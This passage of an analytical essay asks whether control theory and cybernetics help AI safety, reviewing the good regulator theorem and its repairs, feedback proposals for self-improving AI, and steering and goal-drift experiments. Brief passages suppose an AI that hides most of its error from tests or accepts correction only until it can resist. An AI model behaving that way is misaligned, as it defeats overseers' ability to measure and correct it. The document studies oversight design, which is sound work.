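A survey would therefore have to test knowledge as well as ask about it. The LessWrong reader who disclaimed any study of control and then cited a textbook is a reason not to rely on what people say they know. A good question would avoid technical vocabulary. For example, suppose that every day a supervisor measures how far a system is from its target and applies a correction 1.5 times as large as the error. Does the system settle down? What if each measurement is a day old? Like the simple regulator with a gain of 1.5, the system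 settles with fresh measurements but not with day-old ones. A respondent who gets both answers right and can explain them knows something about feedback, even if they have never heard of Nyquist.

Bo and colleagues provide a model for the rest of the questionnaire. They studied the shortage of research with human subjects in AI safety and ethics, asking how often respondents used various methods, how useful they thought the methods were, and how far lack of knowledge or resources had held them back. They also interviewed 17 researchers. This let them distinguish people who valued a method but could not use it from people who saw little value in it. They found that unfamiliarity with the methods and disagreement about what counts as good evidence both contributed to the shortage. Both may well limit the use of control theory too.

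Bo and colleagues acknowledge that the people who agreed to be interviewed were probably more interested in human research than most. A survey with "control theory" in its title would likewise attract people already interested in the subject, so the questions would be better placed in a longer survey about technical methods.

Safety researchers' scores would be hard to interpret without comparison groups. The survey should include other AI researchers with similar degrees, to separate the effect of the founders' backgrounds from that of the older split between AI and control. It should also include control engineers, to check whether the questions measure knowledge of the control literature.

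If 45% of other AI researchers and 30% of safety researchers could solve the stability problem, a survey would need about 160 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of significance. Bo and colleagues had 32 technical researchers. With two groups of that size, a survey would reliably detect only a much larger difference, such as 63% against 30%.

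## What happened when alignment researchers took up the good regulator theorem?

Alignment researchers have studied at least one result from cybernetics closely and found that it proves much less than its title suggests. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) presents a theorem about regulators, the parts of a system that keep some outcome within limits despite disturbances. Roger Conant was an engineer at the University of Illinois, where Ashby, the builder of the homeostat, worked in von Foerster's laboratory. If the title were true, a capable AI system would have to contain a model of its surroundings, and safety researchers might be able to find and examine that model. The proof does not support this, and from 2021 alignment researchers tried to prove something closer to the title.

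### Requisite variety

Ashby had already found a limit on what a regulator can do, the law of requisite variety. Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, explained it as a game. A player called D, who represents the disturbance, chooses a row of a table. A player called R, the regulator, sees the row and then chooses a column. The entry where they meet is the outcome. Suppose D has four rows to choose from and R has two columns:

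| Disturbance | Response α | Response β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | b |
| 2 | b | a |
| 3 | c | d |
| 4 | d | c |

R's task is to make the outcome vary as little as possible. If R always answers α, all four outcomes can occur. If R answers the four rows with α, β, α and β, the outcomes are a, a, c and c, so only two occur. R cannot do better. No outcome appears twice in the same column, so with two columns each outcome can cover at most two rows, and four rows need at least two outcomes.

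Ashby usually measured variety in logarithms, which turns the division into a subtraction. If the four disturbances are equally likely, identifying which one occurred takes 2 bits, or two yes-or-no questions. A choice between two responses supplies 1 bit. At least 2 − 1 = 1 bit of variation therefore remains in the outcome, and R would need at least four responses to remove it.

The law depends on no column containing the same outcome twice. When outcomes repeat, the surroundings provide some of the regulation. Ashby's extended version allows an outcome to appear up to k times in a column, which lowers the limit by the logarithm of k. With k equal to 2, the limit in the example is 2 − 1 − 1 = 0, so two responses may be enough. A tortoise's shell needs no responses at all, because it turns many kinds of blow into the same negligible disturbance.

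Some critics of the law overlook this condition. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an online article, gives the example of a bacterium that can only raise or lower the rate of its random movements, yet copes with a complex environment. Ashby's extended version allows this if many different disturbances lead to the same outcome. Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, called the law "a limited tautology" and warned that designers who treat it as a fact about the world may miss options. Ashby would have agreed with part of this, since he wrote that the law does not depend on experiment because it is a theorem about which arrangements of a table are possible. An engineer still has to find out whether the condition holds for a particular machine.

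### The theorem of 1970

Conant and Ashby used three variables. S is the state of the system, R is the regulator's response, and Z is the outcome. A fixed rule determines Z from S and R. At an airport, S might be the aircraft's positions and remaining fuel, R the events in the control tower, and Z the result, good or bad.

A regulator is good, by their definition, if it makes the entropy of Z as low as possible. Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are:

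H(Z) = −Σ p log₂ p,

where the sum runs over the probabilities p of the different outcomes. It is 0 bits when the outcome is always the same and 1 bit when two outcomes are equally likely. The definition follows from Ashby's earlier view that a good regulator blocks information. In 1956 he had imagined choosing between two water-baths and preferring the one whose temperature record gave no clue to the draughts and cold objects it had met. Entropy also works for outcomes that people can classify but not measure, such as the species of fish in a trawl.

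A small table is enough to show how the proof works. Suppose the three states are equally likely:

| System state | Response r₁ | Response r₂ |
|---|---|---|
| s₁ | a | b |
| s₂ | b | a |
| s₃ | a | a |

Start with a regulator that answers s₁ with r₁ and tosses a coin in the other two states. Outcome a then has a probability of 5/6 and b a probability of 1/6, so the entropy is 0.65 bits. The argument goes as follows:

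1. In s₂, the coin toss leads sometimes to a and sometimes to b. Since a is already the likelier outcome overall, using r₂ more often makes the outcome more predictable. Using r₂ every time brings the entropy down to 0.
2. The same move is available whenever a regulator uses two responses in one state and they lead to different outcomes. Shifting probability towards the likelier outcome always lowers the entropy. (If the two are equally likely, a shift in either direction lowers it.) So in any given state, all the responses that an optimal regulator uses must lead to the same outcome. This is the main lemma.
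3. In s₃ both responses lead to a, so the coin toss does no harm, but it achieves nothing either. Conant and Ashby called a regulator with such a feature "unnecessarily complex". Using r₁ every time leaves the entropy at 0.
4. The regulator now has exactly one response for each state. In mathematical terms, R is a deterministic function of S.

The theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator always has this form.

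### From a function to a "model"

Conant and Ashby called any such function a model of the system, which is a very loose use of the word. The regulator in the example gives the response r₁ in both s₁ and s₃, so an observer who knew only its responses could not tell these two states apart. In their paper's abstract they claim an isomorphism, which would preserve all such distinctions, but they prove only that there is a mapping, which can lose them.

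It can even lose all of them. If we change one entry in the table so that s₂ with r₁ also gives a, a device stuck on r₁ becomes optimal. That device counts as a function of S, and therefore as a model, even though it ignores the system completely.

The words "every good" in the title also overstate the result. The theorem excludes unnecessarily complex regulators, as Conant and Ashby acknowledged after the proof. "Good" means perfect by the entropy test, so the theorem doesn't cover a regulator that falls slightly short.

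The most serious weakness of the proof is its assumption that the regulator has exact information about S. Under that assumption, the regulator's response can depend only on S and on chance, so Conant and Ashby only had to prove that chance does not help to show that R is a function of S. From this they concluded that anyone designing a regulator has to build a model, and that the brain must model its environment.

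The paper still became famous, with more than 1,700 citations by 2024. Crutchfield uses it in *Requisite Complexity* to present today's research on complex systems as a revival of Wiener's cybernetics. But careful readers had trouble with it. The mathematician John Baez wrote in 2016 that he had got stuck on its unusual notation and unclear hypotheses, and gave his own guess at the theorem's core instead. A reader later quoted his account of the difficulty in the comments on *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem*.

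### Wentworth's repair

The alignment researcher John Wentworth wrote that post, *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021). He judged that the paper might have "the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen on a math paper", then strengthened the theorem in three stages.

In the first, the regulator receives an observation, X, instead of S itself. If S can be computed from X, the old proof still applies. The simplest optimal regulator then behaves as if it computed S before responding, though its internal workings may be quite different.

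The next stage covers observations that leave S uncertain. Wentworth replaced entropy with expected utility, the average of the scores the designer gives to outcomes. If two observations imply the same probabilities for S, the regulator faces the same decision problem in both cases, so a regulator without needless complexity responds the same way. Its behaviour depends only on those probabilities, called the posterior distribution.

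The last stage concerns what the regulator has to store. Suppose that someone sees one of four kinds of morning sky, which are followed by rain 20%, 20%, 60% and 90% of the time. That evening the person must make a decision using only a note about the sky, which should be as short as possible. If the decision is always whether to take an umbrella, which is worthwhile when the chance of rain is above 50%, the note need only be "yes" or "no". If the decision could be either this or whether to cancel a picnic, which is worthwhile only above 75%, the note must also distinguish 60% from 90%. Distinguishing the two 20% skies would still waste space, so the shortest sufficient note records only the probability of rain.

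Wentworth proved this in general under four conditions:

- The regulator makes optimal decisions.
- Information arrives in stages, so it has to store some of it.
- Storage is costly, so it stores as little as it can.
- Later information can pose many different problems, so that for any two different posterior distributions there is some problem with different best answers.

The information the regulator stores must then be equivalent to the posterior distribution. Conant and Ashby never established this claim about the inside of the regulator. Because the posterior is an estimate of the system's state, "model" is a reasonable word for it.

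This result is also the most relevant to AI. One reader inferred that, under plausible conditions, neural networks trained on complicated tasks will build and use internal models of their environments. That may well be true, but the theorem does not prove it, because training rarely makes a network optimal and a large network has room to store far more than the minimum. To apply the theorem, a researcher would need a version that covers regulators that are good but not optimal and that store somewhat more than they need.

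### Harwood's explanation and generalization

Alfred Harwood, who was on a fellowship in the theory of agents, struggled to find a clear account of the original proof. He found a 44-page primer on a defunct website and a question on a mathematics forum that had gone unanswered for five years, but no explanation in the control theory textbooks he checked. So he wrote *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024), which works through the lemma with examples.

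Harwood also repeated the primer's objection to using entropy to test regulation. A thermostat that reliably held a room at 350°F would get a perfect score, because entropy measures how predictable the temperature is, not whether anyone wants it. Low entropy is usually necessary for reaching a goal, but it isn't sufficient. He thought the theorem was a neat result about random variables but that, on its own, it showed little about models. A reader was surprised that this was the whole theorem and thought it "too obviously true to be interesting".

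A few weeks later, *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (Harwood, 2025) settled whether the result for uncertain observations also holds when the aim is low entropy, a question Wentworth had left open. Entropy is harder to handle than utility because the best response to one observation can depend on the responses to others. Suppose two observations are equally likely, and after either one the regulator can produce outcome a for certain or outcome b for certain. Each response, considered alone, leaves no uncertainty. But if the regulator produces a after one observation and b after the other, the outcome has an entropy of 1 bit, whereas producing the same outcome after both would give zero entropy.

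Harwood's solution was to hold every other response fixed and vary just one. If the regulator tosses a coin after some observation, the distribution of outcomes is a mixture of the two it would get by always choosing one response or the other. A mixture of two different distributions has more entropy than the average of their entropies, so at least one of the fixed choices must give lower entropy than the coin toss. In the three-state table above, always using r₂ in s₂ gives 0 bits and always using r₁ gives 0.92, an average of 0.46. Tossing a coin between them gives 0.65.

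By similar reasoning, the regulator should respond the same way to any two observations that give the same posterior distribution. The proof also allows for randomness in the outcome, so unlike the 1970 theorem, it covers, for example, a regulator that receives only five digits of a ten-digit state.

Harwood was interested in whether a system that behaves like an agent must also be built like one. He pointed out that his theorem doesn't answer this, because it relates the regulator's inputs to its outputs without constraining its internal structure. The same is true of the 1970 theorem and of Wentworth's version for uncertain observations. Of these results, only Wentworth's result about storage constrains the internal structure.

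### The thermostat objection

Richard Kennaway, a reader of Harwood's explanation, objected that the theorem doesn't apply to an ordinary thermostat. A thermostat measures room temperature, which is Z. It neither senses nor models the weather, open windows or the other disturbances that make up S. Kennaway argued that the theorem leaves out every control system that senses the variable it controls, and he believed that all control systems do this.

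Conant and Ashby had considered such devices. They called their regulation "error-controlled" and judged it "primitive and demonstrably inferior", because the regulator can respond only after an error occurs. They contrasted it with how a cow responds to a cold wind. The cow's nervous system detects the cold at the skin and raises heat production before the blood cools.

They were right that error control has a limit. For example, a simple regulator might subtract K times the error x at each step, after which a disturbance of +1 or −1, equally likely, is added to the result. If K is 1, the regulator removes all of the old error, and the next error equals the disturbance. One bit of variation therefore remains however long the regulator runs. A regulator that could sense the disturbance in time would subtract that too and hold the error at 0.

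But this doesn't make the thermostat a bad regulator by any ordinary standard. As Kennaway pointed out, a device that worked only from causes would need data on the outdoor temperature, how well the walls conduct heat, the heater's power, and the number of people and pets in the room. Its designer would still need a thermometer to calibrate it.

Other readers tried to apply the theorem to the thermostat by dividing time into steps. They took S to be the current temperature and Z to be the temperature a little later, so the thermostat's response is a function of S. Kennaway rejected this treatment because a thermostat works in continuous time and its actions affect what it measures next. Even if the treatment is allowed, the theorem applies only if a switch that turns on below 19 degrees counts as a model. The thermostat objection therefore refutes the claim in the paper's title but not its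 mathematics. It also shows that the theorem covers little of control theory, since the theorem doesn't deal with delay or stability.

LessWrong members had argued about this before. A reader of *Without models*, an earlier post about control systems, complained in a comment that its author had never defined "model". The reader thought any property people see in a system is really part of their interpretation of it.

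### A theorem about interpretation

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) formalized a similar idea in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*. They presented it at an artificial life conference. Researchers in that field had built many simple machines that perform tasks with no apparent model.

In their definition, an observer first decides which combined states of the regulator and its environment are acceptable. The regulator is good if there is a non-empty set of acceptable states that the whole system never leaves once inside. This definition requires neither minimum entropy nor simplicity. For each of the regulator's internal states, the observer can then attribute to it the belief that the environment is in one of the states that the set pairs with that internal state.

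A thermostat with a heater makes this concrete. Suppose that the room warms by 1 degree per step when the heater is on and cools by 1 degree when it is off. The thermostat turns the heater off when it reads 21 degrees and on when it reads 19. Once running, the system cycles through four states:

| Heater | Temperature now | Next reading | Heater next |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | 19 | 20 | on |
| on | 20 | 21 | off |
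| off | 21 | 20 | off |
| off | 20 | 19 | on |

An observer can interpret "on" as the belief that the room is at 19 or 20 degrees, and "off" as the belief that it is at 20 or 21. These beliefs change as a reasonable person's would. Someone who thinks the room is at 19 or 20 and runs the heater for one step should expect 20 or 21. If the next reading is 21, the thermostat switches to "off", and if it is 20, the thermostat stays "on". In both cases, the resulting belief includes the actual reading. The belief is less precise than the reading, but it is never wrong, and it always implies that the temperature is acceptable.

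Virgo and colleagues proved that such an interpretation exists for every good regulator by their definition, including one that cannot observe its whole environment. They restricted the proof to systems that move in discrete steps without randomness, and they don't consider the extension to random systems obvious.

The theorem is general enough to cover even a doorstop, because an observer can attribute to the doorstop the permanent belief that the door is in some acceptable state. Virgo and colleagues call this model trivial and contrast it with a detective's beliefs, which change with every clue. They therefore reject the advice that a designer must always begin by building a model. The theorem offers little help to safety researchers hoping to find a world model inside a neural network, because it guarantees that the network can be interpreted as having a model whether or not there is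 anything interesting to find.

### Delay, credit and improvement

Fifty-one years passed between Conant and Ashby's paper and Wentworth's repair. The split between cybernetics and AI can explain only part of the delay, because alignment research hardly existed for the first three decades. People in other fields cited the theorem often in the meantime, but few seem to have checked whether the proof matched the title.

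The delay probably did alignment researchers very little harm. They would have learned from the 1970 theorem only that an optimal regulator with perfect information gains nothing from randomness. If they had read the paper earlier and trusted its title, it might have misled them. Ashby's law of requisite variety is sounder, since its condition is explicit and its conclusion follows from that condition.

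Alignment researchers worked from the original theorem rather than reinventing it under a new name. Wentworth and Harwood both kept the old name in their titles and discussed the original proof in detail, though rudely. Virgo and colleagues in turn credited Baez and Wentworth with having already noted, in blog posts, that the proof doesn't establish the claim in the original paper's title. The resulting literature is small. LessWrong's index page for the subject, *Good Regulator Theorems*, lists five posts from 2021 to 2024 and describes the original as a theorem that "supposedly proves" its famous claim.

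The newcomers improved on the original theorem. They removed the assumption of perfect information, and Wentworth found conditions under which a regulator really must store a model. The significance of these results is less clear. *Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For*, by a graduate student at the University of Illinois, argues that such results are simple consequences of a known theorem about summarising information. In a reply that is evidently his, Wentworth agrees fully about the 1970 theorem and partly about the newer version.

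However, the alignment researchers began with a cybernetic theorem that leaves out feedback, when control engineers already had a related result that includes it, the internal model principle. Virgo and colleagues trace this principle to a 1976 paper by Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham. Roughly, a feedback controller can remove an error completely only if it contains something that generates the same kind of signal as the one it has to follow or cancel. The air conditioner that also responds to its accumulated error is an example. In steady sunshine, the accumulated total keeps the cooling constant after the error has gone, and this constant output is the controller's "model" of the sunshine.

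Some alignment researchers have since turned to this principle. *The Internal Model Principle*, a post written during the Dovetail research fellowship, explains it and asks whether it can help answer questions about agents' internal structure. The post says that in the usual statement of the principle "every word needs a footnote". Control engineers do not necessarily know the principle. When the Illinois student asked a friend and a teacher in electrical and computer engineering about it, neither recognised it, and the teacher called it trivial once the student explained it.

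## Would more control theory help AI safety?

People can check on a machine and correct it without knowing any control theory. The mathematics helps only if they can use it to work out something they would not have guessed, such as how large a correction can be before it does harm. Since 2025 several researchers have argued that work on alignment or AI agents needs more control theory or more cybernetics. They make a good case for using feedback, but most of them make a weaker case for using the theory.

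### Steering a system that improves itself

Beren Millidge bases his 2025 proposal for self-improving AI on an analogy with a rocket to Mars. A rocket that nobody can steer after launch needs an impossibly exact launch angle, but one that can measure and correct its course can start with quite a large error. Millidge thinks many writers on alignment have treated AI like the rocket that can't be steered, assuming that developers must give it exactly the right values before it starts to redesign itself. He proposes that developers test the system after each round of improvement and retrain or edit it when it moves away from the target.

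Simple arithmetic supports Millidge. Suppose that each round of self-improvement enlarges any error in the system's values by 10%. An initial error of 1 grows to about 13,800 after 100 rounds, and an initial error 100 times smaller still grows to 138. If developers measure the error at the start of each round and subtract 0.6 times that amount during the round, the error halves each round. Subtracting any multiple between 0.1 and 2.1 also shrinks the error, so correction matters far more than a precise start. But this assumes that one number describes the error and that developers can measure it. Millidge offered no equations for self-improvement and ran no tests.

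The LessWrong reader who objected that nobody knows the physics of self-improvement also called control theory "a framework at best". Millidge had already partly answered this objection by arguing that simple controllers often work on systems too complicated to model in detail. However, he accepted that a designer must at least know which way each correction will move the system.

Control theory could still help if developers had a reliable measure of misalignment. Another reader thought it would be unnecessary then, since developers could adjust the model's weights until the measure reached zero, but repeated adjustment is a feedback loop and can overshoot. The reader was right, though, that no controller can make up for a bad measurement.

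Another objection was that control theory usually deals with quantities that vary smoothly, while a small change to an AI system might have a large effect. Minsky had objected to hill-climbing in 1960 for much the same reason. Control theory can handle movement in separate rounds, as the arithmetic above shows, but sudden changes in how the system responds are a problem because a gain that was safe in one round may be unsafe in the next.

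Millidge's most practical suggestion is to pause the system after each round until the tests are finished. This removes the danger of delay because the measurements are never out of date, and it doesn't require a theory of self-improvement. But it only works if developers are willing to wait, and Millidge thought a general pause in AI progress was very unlikely.

### Guarantees without an exact model

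*Out of Control* (Perrier, 2025) argues that alignment research lacks the general guarantees of formal control theory. A team might try thousands of hostile prompts on a model and find no failure, but that wouldn't guarantee the same result with other prompts or another model. A control engineer would try to prove that a system stays within safe limits under every disturbance up to a stated size.

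One objection is that nobody has a usable model of a system with billions of parameters. Perrier replies that several branches of control theory were designed for uncertainty. Robust control, for example, looks for one controller that works for every system in a given range. Suppose a controller responds to an error x with a correction Kx, and the correction has b times its intended effect, so the next error is x − bKx. The designer knows only that b is between 0.5 and 4. The error shrinks when bK is between 0 and 2. Since b is at most 4, any positive K below 0.5 guarantees that the error shrinks, though it may shrink slowly if b turns out to be small.

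The guarantee depends on the range of b. If b could also be negative, meaning that retraining sometimes made the fault worse, no fixed K would be safe. Adaptive control can help here by estimating b during operation. If the error is 10, K is 0.5 and the next error is 15, the controller can calculate that b is −1 and reverse its corrections. But by then the first correction has already made the error worse, and the estimate is useful only while b stays roughly the same. When someone is correcting a powerful system that keeps redesigning itself, the first mistake may be harmful and b may keep changing.

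Robust and adaptive control can work on systems that engineers understand only roughly, if the engineers can bound the uncertainty or the controller can learn fast enough. Perrier proposes no such bounds for an actual language model and reports no experiment.

### What the measurements leave out

The paper contains a toy model that shows a limit its conclusion doesn't mention. At each training step, the new weights equal the old weights minus an update, plus noise. A safety score, such as a measure of toxicity, is a known weighted sum of the weights, plus more noise. A Kalman filter estimates the weights from the score, and a regulator uses the estimate to choose the next update. With a single weight and every cost and variance set to 1, this is Kalman's one-variable problem again, and the regulator and the filter both have a gain of 0.618.

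Perrier writes down a filter that has settled into a steady state and calls the combined design optimal, but no such steady state exists when independent noise affects more than one weight. Suppose there are two weights and the score is their sum. Weights of 5 and −5 give the same score as two zeros, and later measurements can't tell the cases apart because the difference between the weights never affects the sum. If noise adds a variance of 1 to each weight at every step, the variance of their difference grows by 2 per step without limit. With a billion weights, a single score would measure only one of a billion independent directions.

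Engineers call the missing property observability. The invisible changes might be harmless, or they might affect behaviour that the score does not cover. Millidge points out that developers can read every weight and internal signal of their models, whereas no engineer can measure everything inside a chemical plant. But developers can't yet calculate from those numbers what a model would do in every situation, so they can measure alignment only partially.

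Having very many dimensions doesn't by itself rule out control theory, since only a few may matter for a given purpose. The harder problem is turning a goal such as honesty into an error signal. Perrier answers that any method that optimises a score will exploit the gap between the score and what people want. That is true, but showing that other methods share the problem doesn't solve it.

A system that anticipates its controller poses an even worse problem. Suppose the true error is 10 and the system has learned to hide 8 of it from the tests. The controller detects an error of 2 and removes it, leaving 8. If the designer knows that the system can never hide more than 8, there is still a weak guarantee that the remaining error will be at most 8. Perrier proposes using game theory, in which the controller treats the system as an opponent and plans for its best reply. This requires a list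 of the system's possible moves, and a system more capable than its designers may find moves they didn't list.

In a related objection to Millidge, a reader argued that pessimists about AI mostly fear a system that has the wrong goals from the start and accepts correction only until it can resist. Small errors that grow are mostly not their concern. In the regulator's terms, K would fall to zero just when the developers most needed it.

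### Cybernetic laws for agents and people

*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies cybernetics to AI agents, programs in which a language model acts, observes the results and continues for thousands of steps. It matches six cybernetic ideas with six design principles. The ideas are feedback, requisite variety, homeostasis, the black box, second-order cybernetics and the limited capacity of a communication channel.

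Some of the resulting advice is specific. When an agent edits a program, the surrounding software should run the tests and refuse the next edit until the agent has diagnosed any failure. To prevent goal drift, in which an agent gradually departs from its assigned goal, the software should restate the original task every 20 to 50 steps. If the same requirements are still unmet after several checks, a slower process should revise the goal or ask a person. Wang and colleagues take this two-level design from Ashby's ultrastability.

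The advice is sensible, but it does not follow from the cybernetic laws. Nothing in Ashby's work yields an interval of 20 to 50 steps, and the paper states requisite variety without the condition on repeated outcomes that makes it a theorem. An engineer would also worry about the slower process, because a loop that is allowed to revise the goal could move it towards whatever the agent is already doing. Wang and colleagues partly address this by asking for revisions to be justified against the original task.

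They also respond to critics who find cybernetics too philosophical, saying that their recommendations are specific and falsifiable. That is fair, although they have not tested any. They answer critics who see nothing new in the proposal by saying that cybernetics explains why existing practices work. A successful prediction would be better evidence than an explanation of what engineers had already found by trial and error.

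*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) uses cybernetics to define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Someone in control must be able to set and reset goals, have a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and have enough variety in their responses to cope with disturbances. The goals of a system's parts must also fit those of the whole. On this definition, people can lose control without any AI system gaining it. One of the paper's examples is courts swamped with AI-generated fake evidence. A court that can check 100 exhibits a week but receives 130 will be three weeks behind after ten weeks, even though every AI system involved has done what its user asked.

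The paper illustrates this definition but tests nothing. Chin and colleagues deliberately made it broader than an engineer's, so that it would cover governments as well as chemical plants. That breadth leaves "plausibly" and "reliably" to be settled case by case, so nobody can use the definition to calculate when control will fail. It is more useful as a checklist for finding the weak part of an institution.

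### Two experiments

The best test so far concerns activation steering, a way of changing a language model's behaviour without retraining it. Researchers compare the model's average internal activity on two kinds of text, such as toxic and harmless, and add a multiple of the difference to that activity as it passes through the model's layers. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues showed in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) that common versions of this method are proportional controllers, with layers in place of time steps. They proved that, under stated conditions, such a controller leaves a standing error, like the air conditioner that settles a degree too warm. So they added the two usual remedies, which respond to the accumulated error and to how fast the error is changing.

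They then measured how often two small models produced toxic text on 1,000 prompts, averaged over ten runs:

| Model | Without steering | Best earlier method | With the added terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 4.17% | 0.68% | 0.51% |
| Llama3-8B | 5.80% | 1.21% | 0.72% |

This work is ahead of the other proposals because it used control theory both to predict a fault in existing methods and to supply a remedy. However, the gain over the best earlier method is small, and the two methods' margins of error overlap for both models. The steered models also did slightly worse on a test of general knowledge. Nguyen and colleagues calculate the corrections from averages over training examples, so the controller does not observe and respond to individual conversations.

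Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) come closer to Millidge's subject in *SAHOO*. They put the model Qwen3-8B through up to 20 cycles of self-improvement on each of 189 tasks. They combined changes in meaning, vocabulary, structure and overall output into an index, and a run stopped if the index passed 0.44. The quality score for code rose from 0.672 to 0.795, while the index averaged 0.32.

This monitor can end a run but doesn't calculate a correction. The result that most resembles a stability test is also unclear, because the paper reports both that 27.5% of tasks converged and that 91.5% did. One task oscillated so much that it accounted for 117 of the 170 times a cycle undid earlier progress. Sahoo and colleagues treat that task as an outlier, but a control engineer would have wanted to know why it oscillated.

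### Goal drift as a control problem

Goal drift is a useful case for asking what an engineer would add, because researchers have already measured it. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) found that every agent tested tended to drift more when it had to adapt over a long period under pressure. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the earlier paper's stock-trading simulation with newer models. An agent had to maximise a fund's profit while messages pressed it to cut emissions. When the whole fund is invested, the drift score is the fraction held in the wrong stocks, so 20% gives a score of 0.2.

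The newer models showed almost no drift over 30 steps. But when they took over from a weaker agent that had drifted, many continued its mistakes, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal. In a related test, several models put new money into the right stocks but failed to sell the wrong ones they had inherited.

Before designing a controller for such an agent, an engineer would have to specify the following:

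| Item | In the trading simulation | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| State: whatever in the past affects the next step | the holdings and the text of the agent's history | the drift score leaves out the text |
| Measurement | the share in the wrong stocks | it may miss other kinds of drift |
| Reference: the value to aim for | a score of 0 | the score cannot go below 0, so it cannot show overcorrection |
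| Input | a reminder or an order to sell | nobody knows in advance how strongly the agent will respond |
| Delay | the age of the latest score | in quarters without investment, the researchers reuse the previous score |

The engineer would also need a stability condition, which is easier to see with a target that the agent can miss on either side. Suppose that the owner wants 40% of the fund in low-emission stocks, and that the messages push the share up by 2 percentage points at every step. A supervisor measures the excess over 40% and orders the agent to reduce it by K times that amount, but the measurement is k steps old. The next error is then

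current error + 2 − K × (error k steps ago).

If the error settles, the correction must exactly cancel the 2 points of pressure, so the standing error is 2/K. A larger K makes it smaller, but the delay limits K. Matsunaga, in *The asymptotic stability of xₙ₊₁ − xₙ + Axₙ₋ₖ = 0*, gives the exact condition from earlier work, which is that K must be between 0 and 2 cos(kπ/(2k + 1)). The results are:

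| Age of the measurement, in steps | K must be below | Standing error must be above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 point |
| 1 | 1 | 2 points |
| 2 | 0.618 | 3.2 points |
| 5 | 0.285 | 7.0 points |
| 10 | 0.149 | 13.4 points |

With this kind of correction, a supervisor ten steps behind can't hold the share within 13 points of the target, however strictly the orders are worded. The gain that was best for Kalman's one-variable problem is exactly the limit for a two-step delay, so a controller that is ideal with fresh measurements would swing forever with measurements two steps old. Few people would guess either result. An engineer could remove the standing error by also responding to the accumulated error, but would then have a second gain to keep within safe limits.

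All this assumes that the agent responds in proportion to its orders. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, tried to estimate such a rule from data. They measured how far a model's word probabilities diverged from those of GPT-4.1 at each turn of a conversation, then fitted a straight line relating the change in divergence to its current level. They argued that a negative slope shows a force pulling the model back. In the regulator's terms, a slope of −0.5 corresponds to a K of 0.5.

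Three of the six slopes are within 0.05 of −1. But independent random numbers around a fixed average also give a slope of −1, because an unusually high number is usually followed by a lower one. In those three cases, drift may not carry over from one turn to the next, leaving nothing to pull back. The slope for one small Llama model with reminders is −2.44, which would mean swings that grow at every turn. The study found bounded divergence, so the fitted line probably describes that model poorly, perhaps because the conversations had only eight turns.

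In simulated customer conversations, restating the goal at turns 4 and 7 reduced average divergence by between 6% and 12%. Dongre and colleagues chose those turns in advance, so the reminders came whether or not the model had drifted. The experiment shows that reminders can work as a control input, but it didn't test whether they would work better if feedback determined their timing.

### What would count as a demonstrated benefit

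A fair trial would use the same agent to compare reminders given on a fixed schedule with an equal number given in response to measured drift. It would also need to test a strong conventional alternative, such as a clearer instruction. Menon and colleagues found that a more explicit instruction was enough to make GPT-5-mini follow the goal consistently after a takeover, and newer models resist ordinary pressure without any controller. If a clearer instruction works as well as a feedback loop, developers have little reason to build the loop.

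If the feedback version succeeds, that would show that feedback helps, but researchers would have to use control theory to predict something in advance to show that the theory helps too. They could fit the agent's response in one set of runs, then predict which corrections will settle in another. If the simple rule above holds, a gain of 0.5 should settle with measurements two steps old, while a gain of 0.7 should produce growing swings until the share reaches its natural limits.

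For safety, the agent would also have to improve on tests that the controller never used, including some in which researchers had deliberately trained the agent to hide its drift. An error bound that held in those tests, and on a new model without refitting, would be the kind of general guarantee Perrier wants, but none of these proposals has produced one yet. The toxicity experiment comes closest to showing a practical benefit. It beat the best earlier method by 0.17 percentage points on one model and 0.49 on the other.

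## Did countries that kept the fields together turn out differently?

If the American split cut AI safety researchers off from control theory, researchers in countries without such a split should know the subject better. This is hard to test, because the fields did not stay fully together in the Soviet Union, China or Britain, and there appears to be no published count of what AI safety researchers in different countries cite. The Soviet Union looks like the best place to check, because its Academy of Sciences officially placed AI under cybernetics. China's most famous control engineer wrote a book called *Engineering Cybernetics*, and Britain had an active cybernetics club before anyone used the name "artificial intelligence".

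### Soviet cybernetics after Stalin

Soviet journalists and philosophers attacked cybernetics until after Stalin's death in 1953. One literary journal counted Wiener among the "charlatans and obscurantists", and research libraries withdrew his book from general circulation. Peters (2012), in *Normalizing Soviet Cybernetics*, argues that the campaign was mainly anti-American and had little to do with what cyberneticians thought. According to Nautilus' *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union*, computer specialists outwardly supported the campaign in political education sessions, then went back to building military control systems on cybernetic principles. Even the phrase "logical operations" was risky, because it might suggest that machines could think.

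In 1952 a military engineer, Anatoly Kitov, found Wiener's book in a secret library and decided that it was serious science. He and the mathematicians Aleksei Lyapunov and Sergei Sobolev wrote an article defending it. Party officials told them to build support with public lectures first, and the article came out in 1955. The Academy had a Council for Cybernetics by 1959, and in 1961 the Party endorsed the subject as a tool for building communism. Soviet cybernetics gained official support about a decade before von Foerster's laboratory in Illinois lost most of its military grants.

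Kitov and his colleagues changed cybernetics while defending it. Peters points out that they based it on the computer, whereas Wiener had based it on the servomechanism, so feedback was less central to Soviet cybernetics from the start. In Baltic Worlds' *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (2009), the historian Slava Gerovitch describes how researchers in fields that had suffered under Stalin protected their work by giving it cybernetic names. Geneticists, for example, practised "biological cybernetics". By 1967 the subject officially included chemistry, transport and law.

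A Soviet scientist could work in cybernetics for years without learning what makes a feedback loop stable. By the 1970s, in Peters' judgement, researchers in the field shared little more than its name and an interest in computer modelling.

### Where the Academy put AI

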